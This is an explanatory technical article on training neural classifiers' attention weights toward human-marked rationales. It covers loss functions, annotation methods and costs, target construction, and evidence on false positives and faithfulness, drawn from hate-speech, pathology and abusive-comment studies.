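# Supervising neural attention with human annotations: the effect on false positives, and whether attention explains decisions

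## What attention weights are and why people supervise them

Attention is a component of many neural networks, including most current systems that classify text and images. It computes a weighted sum of vectors, one for each part of the input, such as a word or an image patch. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the network recomputes them for every input. Attention supervision, also called attention regularisation, trains these weights towards a rationale, which is the set of words or image regions that a person marked as the reason for a label. Researchers who supervise attention mostly want a classifier that produces fewer false positives and weights that show a reader why it made its decision.

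### Attention over a recurrent network

Attention in its present form comes from machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded each source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation.

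A text classifier needs only one such sum per text. A common design starts from a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network, which means that it processes words one at a time and updates a running state. One copy runs from left to right and a second from right to left. Joining their states at position $i$ gives the hidden state $h_i$, a vector that describes word $i$ together with its surroundings. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, a survey of explainable text classification, give the remaining steps, which amount to

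$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad e_i = u_i^\top c, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

The network learns the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ in training. It gives each hidden state a single number, the score $e_i$. The softmax function (the fraction with the exponentials) turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_i$. A final layer then turns the weighted sum $h_\alpha$ into a probability for each class.

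Suppose a three-word text gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the weights. No weight can reach exactly zero, and because the weights always add up to 1, one word can gain weight only if others lose it.

People have read attention weights as measures of importance from the start. Bahdanau and his co-authors plotted the weights behind their French translations to show which source words mattered more for each word of the output. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the last English word, rather than on the first. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, also call each weight a direct indication of how important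 its vector is relative to the others. A weight of 0.665 on the first position sets how much that position's vector counts in the sum, but it doesn't show that the first word supplied two thirds of the evidence, because the vector is a hidden state that also carries information from neighbouring words. Researchers still dispute how far attention weights explain a decision.

### Self-attention, heads and the [CLS] token

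Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and built a model, the transformer, out of attention and simple feed-forward layers. Its main ingredient is self-attention, in which every position of an input computes weights over all positions of the same input. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives the score, and the weighted sum runs over the values:

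$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning. Vaswani and colleagues used a $d_k$ of 64, so they divided by 8.

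For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the softmax yields an $n \times n$ matrix $A$. Row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ places on every position, and each row sums to one. A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The output vectors of each layer are the input to the next.

BERT is a transformer that learns general features of language by predicting masked words before it is trained for a particular task. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) describes it as having 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 attention matrices for every text. A text of 20 tokens therefore has 57,600 attention weights in BERT, compared with 20 in the LSTM classifier above, so anyone who wants to supervise a transformer's attention has to choose which weights to supervise.

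The usual choice rests on how BERT classifies. The model places a special token, [CLS], at the start of every text, and the classification head, a small output layer, takes only the final vector at that position, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The row of $A$ that belongs to [CLS] therefore looks like the counterpart of the LSTM's $\alpha$. For layer $l$ and head $h$ it is

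$$\mathbf{a}^{(l,h)} = A^{(l,h)}_{[\mathrm{CLS}],:}\,.$$

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) supervises this row. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares the row with an average over all the rows, which measures how much weight a token receives from the whole text.

This resembles the LSTM only loosely, because one row of weights at one head is just one of many routes by which information can reach the final [CLS] vector. By the upper layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from across the text. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so information that has reached the [CLS] vector in one layer can carry through to the last layer regardless of the attention weights in between.

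### The training objective

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising a classification loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Nothing in that loss concerns the attention weights themselves; they settle wherever they help to get the labels right. Attention supervision adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} .$$

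The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ measures the distance between the model's attention weights and the human-marked target, and the supervision weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts in training. At $\lambda = 0$, the model trains as usual. After training, the model needs no annotations and classifies new texts by the same procedure as a model trained without attention supervision.

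*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) uses the objective in this form. Its target gives each of the $d$ marked words a weight of $1/d$ and every other word zero. It measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the earlier weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the divergence is 0.41 if the annotator marked only the first word. It is 2.41 if the annotator marked only the third, and training then pushes much harder against the model's current weights. The 2019 paper sets $\lambda$ to 4, while Eilertsen and colleagues use 10 (they write $\alpha$). These values are not comparable, because the papers measure distance differently and the raw losses have different sizes.

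In the LSTM classifier, the alignment loss changes only the parts that produce the attention weights, which are the scoring step and the LSTM below it. The layer that turns the weighted sum into a label learns only from the classification loss. Supervision can therefore move weight onto a marked word, but the classification loss determines how the model uses that word.

### From annotator rationales to supervised attention

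Researchers were collecting reasons along with labels before attention was introduced. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) addressed the credit assignment problem. A film review has hundreds of words, any of which might account for its being positive, and a learner trained only on labels needs many examples to identify which do. One of the three researchers marked the phrases that supported the label in 1,800 reviews. Their classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model without attention weights, so they used the rationales by deleting a marked phrase from a review and requiring the classifier to be less sure of the shortened version than of the original. With the full training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Three of the four people they timed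 took roughly twice as long to mark both rationales and labels as to label alone.

Researchers began supervising attention weights themselves in 2016, first in translation. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) and *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (Liu, Utiyama and colleagues, 2016) both reported that the weights in Chinese-to-English systems matched source words to target words poorly. Both added a term to the training loss that penalized differences between the weights and a set of target alignments. These targets came from alignment programs rather than directly from people, though one program had been trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences. In the experiments of Liu's group, with $\lambda$ at 0.3, the alignment error rate fell from 50.6% to 43.3%, and translations gained an average of 2.2 points of BLEU, a score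 for overlap with human translations. The program that supplied the targets had an error rate of 30.6%, so the network learned its alignments only in part.

Mi and colleagues found that translation was best when they trained the alignment part of the network together with the rest. When they instead fitted the alignment part first, froze it and then trained the rest, translation was far worse than with no supervision. Replacing a weaker alignment program with a better one made no significant difference to translation quality, which is an early hint that a gain from supervised attention need not depend on how good the target is.

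Image captioning introduced attention targets drawn by people. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) used photographs in which annotators had boxed the objects named in a caption, and trained the model to place its attention weight inside the right box as it produced each noun. When the model had to reproduce the reference captions, this training raised the share of weight inside the box from 0.38 to 0.43. Spreading the weight evenly over the image would give 0.32. Captions also improved, though more than half of the weight still fell outside the box. According to Mendez Guzman and colleagues, text classifiers with supervised attention followed in 2018 and 2019.

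### False positives and spurious cues

These early studies aimed to improve accuracy, translations and captions. False positives need separate measures. To illustrate them, suppose a model checks 1,000 posts for hate speech, and 100 of them are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

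The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Precision depends on how common the positive class is. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were hateful, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, a precision of about 7%.

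Most classifiers output a score, and someone picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers sensitivity too, so a drop in false positives is an improvement only if the model still catches about as many true cases. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, two hateful posts with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless posts with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 form six pairs. The hateful post scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can rise while the false-positive rate at the threshold in use stays the same.

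Attention supervision is supposed to reduce false positives caused by spurious cues, which are input features that go with a label in the training data but are not a reason for it. Hate-speech classifiers are the standard example. Eilertsen and colleagues list oversensitivity to identity terms among these classifiers' known biases, and Vargas, Trager and colleagues, in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, attribute the models' weakness to their reliance on surface word cues. If the word "immigrants" appears mostly in hateful training posts, next to insults, the labels alone provide little evidence that the insults, rather than the noun, make those posts hateful. If an annotator marks only the insult, the alignment loss penalises attention weight on "immigrants", and the classifier should no longer flag a harmless post that contains the word but no insult.

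This works only if the false positives come from the cue, rather than from mislabelled training posts or a threshold set too low, and if annotators leave the cue unmarked. Taking weight off the cue must also reduce its influence on the output, which may not happen because the hidden states mix information from neighbouring words. The weights for a harmless post must sum to one like any others, even though the post may contain nothing that counts as evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues apply the alignment loss only to offensive and hateful posts with rationales, so any effect on harmless posts, where every false positive arises, has to carry over from training on those posts.

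### Plausibility and faithfulness

For the second aim, readable decisions, researchers distinguish between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers often score it by overlap with human rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. As an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, the paper describes a classifier with a second component that writes justifications and is trained on ones written by people. The component learns to produce sentences that people accept, but those sentences need not reflect the classifier's computation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences depend on it.

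Attention weights can fail in the same way. Suppose a classifier flags the post "those immigrants are scum" and puts nearly all of its attention weight on "scum", the same word an annotator would have marked. When "immigrants" is replaced with "referees", the classifier no longer flags the post, yet it does flag "my parents are immigrants". The label depended on "immigrants", and the hidden state at "scum" contained information about that earlier word. Most readers would have considered "immigrants" a poor reason for the label, but an attention map with its weight there would have been faithful, and more useful to a developer looking for false positives.

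Attention supervision trains directly for plausibility, since the alignment loss falls as the weights come to agree with the annotators' rationales. A close match after training is therefore a sign that the training worked, but it does not show whether the model's output depends on the marked words.

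## Collecting annotations and turning them into an attention target

An alignment loss needs a target for each text it applies to. People mark the evidence in the text, and a program converts their marks into weights to make the target. The choice of annotators, their instructions and the conversion method all affect where the network learns to place its attention.

### Who marks, and what they mark

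*Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists 43 datasets that contain human rationales. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, annotated 23 of them, and domain experts annotated 11, mostly in medicine and law, where a lay reader may not recognise the evidence.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used crowd workers to build *HateXplain*, the best-known hate-speech dataset. They gave 621 workers a trial batch of 20 posts and kept 253 of the workers for the main task. Three workers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When most of the three chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers also marked the words that justified the label. They marked between five and six words per post on average, and the average post has 23 words.

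Annotators can mark words, phrases, sentences or, in images, pixels, as when radiologists outline an embolism on a scan. Coarse units bring irrelevant material into the target. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset used in *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), annotators marked whole sentences, and the average rationale covers 52 of 336 tokens. A target that weights all the marked tokens equally gives "the" as much weight as the word that answers the question.

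Most projects instruct annotators to mark enough words to support the label, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found very few that ask for every relevant word. Partial marking is fine if people will only read the rationales, but attention supervision gives unmarked words a target weight at or near zero. If a post contains two insults and the annotator stops after marking the first, the loss penalises attention to the second.

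Annotators of hate speech often mark words that can act as spurious cues. In Mathew and colleagues' rationales, the three most common content words for hateful posts are two slurs and "moslems", and the top three for offensive posts include "white". Marking these words is reasonable, because the group under attack is part of what makes a post hate speech rather than general abuse. But training on these marks moves attention towards group names, which also appear in harmless posts.

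### What the marks cost

According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, studies of sentiment and topic classification report that marking rationales at most doubles annotation time, and the extra time shrinks with practice. Annotators have already read the text and found a reason for the label, so they mostly just need to highlight it.

Altieri, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised line attention for tumor attribute classification from pathology reports*, measured both the extra time annotation took and the benefit it brought. They used 250 colon and 250 kidney cancer reports from one hospital. An annotator trained by an oncologist recorded attributes such as the tumour's grade and site, and highlighted one line that gave each value. Recording and highlighting together took 20% longer than recording alone, mainly because of a drop-down menu in the annotation software.

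Their model uses two classifiers and no neural attention. The first, built from decision trees, learns from the highlights to score each line for relevance. The second, a logistic regression, predicts the attribute from the top-scoring lines, weighted by their scores. The table compares the model with the best method trained on labels alone, and with a version that finds lines by searching for keywords chosen by experts. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each case has one label.

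| Labelled reports | Colon: labels only | Colon: keywords | Colon: marked lines | Kidney: labels only | Kidney: keywords | Kidney: marked lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 186 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In most comparisons, the model trained with marked lines matched the best labels-only method using half as many reports. With 32 colon reports it scored 0.80, while the labels-only method scored 0.79 with 64. Marking lines takes 1.2 times the effort per report, so annotating half as many reports takes 60% of the original time. This is the 40% saving that Altieri, Park and colleagues (2020) give in their preprint, *Enriched Annotations for Tumor Attribute Classification from Pathology Reports*.

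The advantage was largest when data were scarce, and for kidney reports it had disappeared by 128 reports. Keywords also accounted for much of the performance on kidney reports, scoring 0.79 with 32 reports and no highlighted lines. Highlighting every relevant line, rather than one, gave a consistent but sometimes small improvement. Pathology reports are easy to annotate this way because a single line often gives the answer. The 20% figure probably doesn't carry over to hate speech or film reviews, where the evidence is scattered and debatable.

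### Eye-tracking as a substitute

Recording where people look would remove the need for annotators to mark the text. In *Sequence classification with human attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) used existing recordings of adults reading newspaper articles, film-review sentences and Wikipedia sentences. For each word, they averaged how long readers' eyes rested on it, then scaled the averages to between 0 and 1. None of these texts belonged to the classification tasks. During training, they alternated at random between batches of labelled texts, which taught the recurrent network to classify, and batches of reading data, which they used only to move its attention weights closer to the scaled reading times.

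Readers look longer at rare words, so Barrett and colleagues trained a control model whose target was each word's rarity in a large collection of British English. They tested the models on sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (sensitivity). Mean F1 was 60.9 with ordinary attention, 61.9 with the rarity target and 62.7 with reading times. A word-frequency list therefore gave more than half of the gain achieved with reading times.

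The gain from reading times was also larger in recall than in precision. Mean precision was 69.3 with reading times and 69.5 with word rarity, so the eye-tracking data did no more than word rarity to prevent false positives. This is unsurprising, because readers with no label in mind look longer at words that are hard to process, whether or not those words are evidence for a label.

### From marks to a distribution

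Each annotator gives every word a one or a zero, and these marks have to be combined into a single set of target weights. Suppose three annotators mark a five-word text and the words get 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 votes. A majority vote keeps the first two words, a union keeps any word with a vote, and an intersection keeps only the word all three chose. Each method produces a mask of ones and zeros, and dividing the mask by its number of ones gives target weights that sum to one.

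The other common conversion is a softmax. With $m_i$ as the mark on word $i$ and $s$ as a sharpness factor, the target is

$$t_i = \frac{\exp(s\,m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,m_j)} .$$

| Target | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes | 0 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, divided by count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Union, divided by count | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Intersection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
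| Votes, divided by total votes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax of majority mask, $s=1$ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Softmax of majority mask, $s=3$ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Softmax of average votes, $s=1$ | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With $s=1$, the softmax of the majority mask leaves about 36% of the weight on the three unmarked words. Each marked word gets only $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of an unmarked one, so the unmarked words' share grows with the length of the post. In a typical HateXplain post, with 23 words of which 5 are marked, 57% of the target would fall on unmarked words. Raising $s$ to 3 cuts that to 15%. Mathew and colleagues, who apply the softmax to the average of the annotators' masks, noticed the problem and tuned a temperature, the inverse of $s$, on validation data. In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) set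 $s$ to 3 or 5. A study that reports a "softmax-normalised" target without giving $s$ leaves much of the target's shape unspecified.

Some researchers use the mask without converting it to a distribution. In its majority-vote version, *Disagreeing Rationales* takes the squared difference between the attention weights and the raw mask of zeros and ones. This loss is smallest when the weights are split equally over the marked words, so it gives the same target as dividing the mask by the number of marked words. If more than one word is marked, the loss never reaches zero, because the weights must sum to one.

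*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) also keeps experts' marks as a raw mask, but first rescales the [CLS] attention weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The loss then no longer measures how much attention falls on the evidence. For example, weights of 0.22, 0.22, 0.187, 0.187 and 0.187 become 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a mask on the first two words gives a loss of zero even though 56% of the attention is on the other three.

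### Cases with nothing to mark

A harmless post has no words that make it harmless, whereas a negative film review contains evidence that it is negative, and a pathology report may state that the tumour has not invaded the blood vessels. Mathew and colleagues give every normal post a uniform target, in which each word's weight is one divided by the length of the post, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still does the same. Eilertsen and colleagues instead leave these posts out of the alignment loss.

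The uniform target is useful because it acts directly on the posts where false positives arise. In a harmless 20-word post, it limits a group name to 5% of the attention weight. That can still be enough to change the decision if the name's hidden state is strongly associated with hate.

Uniform targets also tie the shape of the attention to the label, with concentrated weights for offensive posts and flat ones for normal posts. To produce the right shape, the scoring step must already distinguish the two kinds of post to some extent. Supervision may therefore help partly by giving the lower layers a second training signal about the labels, largely independent of which words the annotators chose. Carton and colleagues suspected a similar leak in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose annotators followed different marking rules for different labels. A model whose training also included the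 marked words alone predicted the labels from those words almost perfectly, which they attributed to the marking rules.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators agree on rationales more than chance, but often not by much. For HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the marks and 0.42 for the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts annotated, alpha is 0.62 for the marks and 0.75 for the labels.

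A majority vote hides this disagreement. For example, one HateXplain post calls people who support illegal immigration and Muslim refugees idiots. All three annotators marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only one marked "idiot". That annotator labelled the post offensive, while the other two labelled it hate speech. The majority mask therefore keeps the topic words and drops the insult.

*Disagreeing Rationales* tests whether targets that preserve disagreement work better. Its "hard" target is the majority mask. Its "soft" target grades each word by how many annotators marked it and is paired with soft labels, so two votes for hate and one for offensive become 0.67 and 0.33. Two intermediate targets, the union and a random sample of words, use ordinary majority labels. The researchers trained BERT models on both datasets, using the attention supervision of Eilertsen and colleagues and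 a second method that first trains the model to predict masked-out rationales. The table shows the results for attention supervision. Token F1 measures overlap with the human marks, and soft accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the labels annotators chose, weighted by their votes.

| Target | HateXplain: accuracy | Token F1 | Soft accuracy | HateBRXplain: accuracy | Token F1 | Soft accuracy |
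|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.644 | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.877 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.877 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.676 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.880 |
| Soft, Kullback–Leibler loss | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.694 | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.876 |
| Soft, cross-entropy loss | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.702 | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.886 |

The researchers conclude that softer targets generally do better. For attention supervision, the clearest support is that soft accuracy on HateXplain rose from 0.644 to about 0.70. But the soft versions changed both the labels and the rationales, and the union target reached 0.692 with ordinary labels, so it is hard to say which change helped. Ordinary accuracy on HateXplain was highest with the majority mask. On HateBRXplain, all five versions are within 1.3 percentage points of one another. Each result comes from a single random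 seed, and differences that small could easily reverse with another seed.

The choice of loss affected the match with human marks more than the choice between hard and soft targets. With the soft target on HateXplain, token F1 was 0.681 under one loss and 0.474 under the other. For properly normalised weights, the two losses differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so they should produce nearly the same attention. The gap probably comes from how the code scales the weights, or from the single seed. The random target is also a weak control, because the attention it produced on HateXplain matched the human marks almost as well as the majority target's did. The sampled words probably overlapped heavily with the marked ones.

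Disagreement over labels limits what any attention target can achieve. The model of Eilertsen and colleagues appeared to misclassify 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and flagging such a post counts as a false positive even though the decision may be correct. The researchers reviewed only posts where the model and the label disagreed, so their count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

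### Marks that do not help a model

Even careful annotations help only sometimes. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), attention regularisation improved the average result on 6 of 14 tasks for BERT and on 8 of 14 for the newer ModernBERT. One possible reason is that the words that justify a label to a person may not be enough for a model to predict it.

Carton and colleagues tested this by deleting everything except the marked words. On MultiRC, a trained BERT model's accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the marks as a whole were informative. The model answered the other 26% of cases wrongly from the marked text, although it had answered about a quarter of those correctly from the full text. In one, the question was whether Mandy likes making pictures of baseball, and the annotator had not marked the sentence about her pictures of flowers.

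They then deliberately removed marked words from the rationales or added irrelevant ones. The rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of the marked words were gone, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. This favours taking the union of annotators' marks over the intersection, at least for models like theirs, in which one network selects words and a second classifies from the selection. With attention supervision, the classifier still receives the whole text, so a missing mark should do less harm.

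Selective supervision, which trains only on rationales from which the model can predict the right label, did not improve accuracy. Its effect was indistinguishable from zero on MultiRC, and it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on the fact-checking set FEVER and 3.2 points on e-SNLI. The models also became worse at finding the useful rationales, possibly because they had fewer examples to learn from. Giving marked words extra weight in the loss, so that missing a marked word was penalized more than including an unmarked one, helped on MultiRC and FEVER.

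Choi and colleagues filter individual words instead of whole rationales. They start from a list of words that matter for the task, such as a public sentiment lexicon, and mark every occurrence. Judging a vocabulary rather than every word in every text cuts annotation decisions by 90% to 98%, and using an existing lexicon requires no new annotation. After training the model with these marks as the attention target, they set the attention weight of one marked word to zero, rescale the others and compare the new prediction with the old. If the prediction barely changes, they halve the mark on that word in that text. They then sharpen the target, retrain and repeat for up to five rounds.

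On film-review sentences, accuracy was 84.0% without supervision, 85.1% with the word list and 85.7% with the filtered list. On a small set of newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was 86.0%, 87.2% and 89.1%. When the researchers had people mark 500 full-length reviews, those marks worked better than the unfiltered word list on the same number of reviews, so the list's main advantage is that it is free to extend.

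The filter has a weakness when the goal is to reduce false positives, because it keeps the marks that agree with what the model already uses. If a classifier relies on a group name and ignores the insult beside it, zeroing the weight on the insult does not change the prediction, so the procedure lowers the mark that was meant to correct the model. A word can also fail the test because another word provides the same evidence.

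In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) convert the words annotators marked into attention targets instead of using the marks directly. They argue that a rationale gives every marked word equal importance, whereas a well-trained model gives most of its weight to a few nouns and adjectives. They trained classifiers on 200 hotel reviews for each of three aspects (location, cleanliness and service). Average accuracy was 84.9% without rationales, 85.2% when the raw rationales supervised the attention, and 90.0% when the target came from the attention of a model trained on a large set of labelled hotel reviews.

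Such a model isn't available when labels are scarce, so Bao and colleagues learned to translate rationales into attention from beer reviews, which are plentiful and come with ratings. They trained attention classifiers on those reviews and used another program to generate rationales for them. They then trained a network to predict the attention weights from the text and its rationale, with an added loss that made its internal representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart. The network's attention targets for the 200 hotel reviews, predicted from human rationales, raised average accuracy to 88.4%.

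Without rationales, a classifier needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three aspects to do as well as one trained on 200 reviews with rationales. If marking rationales doubles the annotation time, those 200 reviews take about as long to annotate as 400 with labels alone, so using rationales saved time on all three aspects. Translating rationales into attention also requires a large labelled dataset from a related task, here at least 30,000 beer reviews for each aspect.

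## Supervising attention in recurrent models

Once researchers have a target from human annotations, they must choose a loss that compares it with the model's attention and decide where in the network to apply that loss. Studies of recurrent networks from 2020 to 2023 show how much these two choices matter. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most text classification, but the older models are easier to analyse because they usually have one attention weight per word.

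### Abusive sentences in YouTube comments

In *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), Gong, Valido and colleagues wanted to detect abuse in comments that are only partly abusive. They collected 11,540 comments from 253 YouTube channels found by searching for "feminism". Seventeen psychology students, working in pairs, labelled each comment and then each of its sentences as abusive or not, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 27.5% of the comments abusive, and 43.4% of the abusive comments contained both abusive and non-abusive sentences.

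The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. When trained on labels alone, it sometimes gave high attention weights to the wrong words. For example, one commenter told someone not to fret and then insulted them, and the model gave "fret" a high weight instead of the insult.

The attention target is one for each word in an abusive sentence and zero for every other word, divided by the number of ones. The comments average 32 words and 2.3 sentences, or about 14 words per sentence, so if one sentence is abusive, each of its words typically gets about 7% of the target. Most comments in the data have no abusive sentence, so the formula divides by zero. Gong and colleagues don't explain how they handled these comments.

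They tried three alignment losses, each with a supervision weight of 0.2. The L1 loss sums the absolute differences between the attention weights and the target, and the L2 loss uses squared differences. For example, if a four-word comment has attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last two words belong to an abusive sentence, the target is 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the L1 loss is 1.4 and the squared L2 loss is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.50.

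These losses behave differently on longer texts. If a 32-word comment has 16 abusive words and the attention is spread evenly, every attention weight is off by 1/32, so the L1 loss is 1 but the squared L2 loss is only 0.03. With a supervision weight of 0.2, the squared loss adds 0.006 to the training objective, while the classification loss of an undecided two-class model is 0.69. At this supervision weight, a squared loss therefore has little influence on the attention in a comment of ordinary length.

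Gong and colleagues objected to both losses on other grounds. The model can give each word a different weight, whereas the target gives every word in an abusive sentence the same one, so they doubted that a direct comparison was meaningful. Their third loss, the "encoded" loss, first passes the target $t$ and the attention weights $\alpha$ through two small trainable encoders:

$$\tilde t = \tanh(W_G\,t + b_G), \qquad \tilde\alpha = \tanh(W_M\,\alpha + b_M), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\,\tilde t^{\top}\tilde\alpha .$$

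The matrices $W_G$ and $W_M$ and the vectors $b_G$ and $b_M$ are learned in training. The loss is low when the two encoded vectors point the same way.

The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. A random ranking would score about 0.275, the share of comments that are abusive.

| Alignment loss | Use of the sentence labels | ROC AUC | PR AUC | F1 |
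|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 0.796 | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| None | Extra training texts | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| L2 | Attention target | 0.810 | 0.636 | 0.608 |
| L1 | Attention target | 0.814 | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| Encoded | Attention target | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.624 |

The second row is the important baseline because that model had the same sentence labels as the supervised ones. Compared with it, the encoded loss raised ROC AUC from 0.803 to 0.826, PR AUC from 0.633 to 0.654 and F1 from 0.615 to 0.624. Gong and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant, but their t-test probably overstates the certainty because the five splits reuse the same comments.

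Adding the labelled sentences as training texts had already raised PR AUC by 0.048, more than twice the further gain from the encoded loss. The L1 and L2 losses, which compare the attention with the target directly, added 0.005 and 0.003, and the L2 model had a lower F1 than the baseline. Some of the difference between the baseline and the supervised models could arise because the baseline was also trained on each extra sentence in isolation, while the supervised models were trained on sentences only within their comments.

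A second experiment sorted abusive comments by type: gender, race, appearance or ideology. Race had few examples, and a separate classifier for it reached a PR AUC of 0.307 when the labelled sentences were added as extra training texts. The encoded loss raised this to 0.354. Training one network on all four types, without attention supervision, raised it to 0.505, and adding the encoded loss to that network gave 0.551. Sharing a network across the types therefore helped far more than supervising attention, although the encoded loss still added 0.10 to the shared network's score on ideology.

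### Whether the encoded loss requires alignment

The encoded loss gave the best results, but it can fall even when the attention does not align with the target. Each entry of an encoded vector lies between −1 and 1, so the loss is lowest when the two vectors agree in every entry and all the entries are close to 1 or −1. The encoders can produce such vectors whatever their inputs. If both matrices are zero and every entry of $b_G$ and $b_M$ is 3, every encoded entry is $\tanh 3 = 0.995$. Each pair of entries then contributes −0.99 to the loss, almost the minimum, for any comment and any attention weights, so the loss stops influencing the attention.

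The classification loss can't prevent this, because the encoders play no part in classifying and learn only from the alignment loss.

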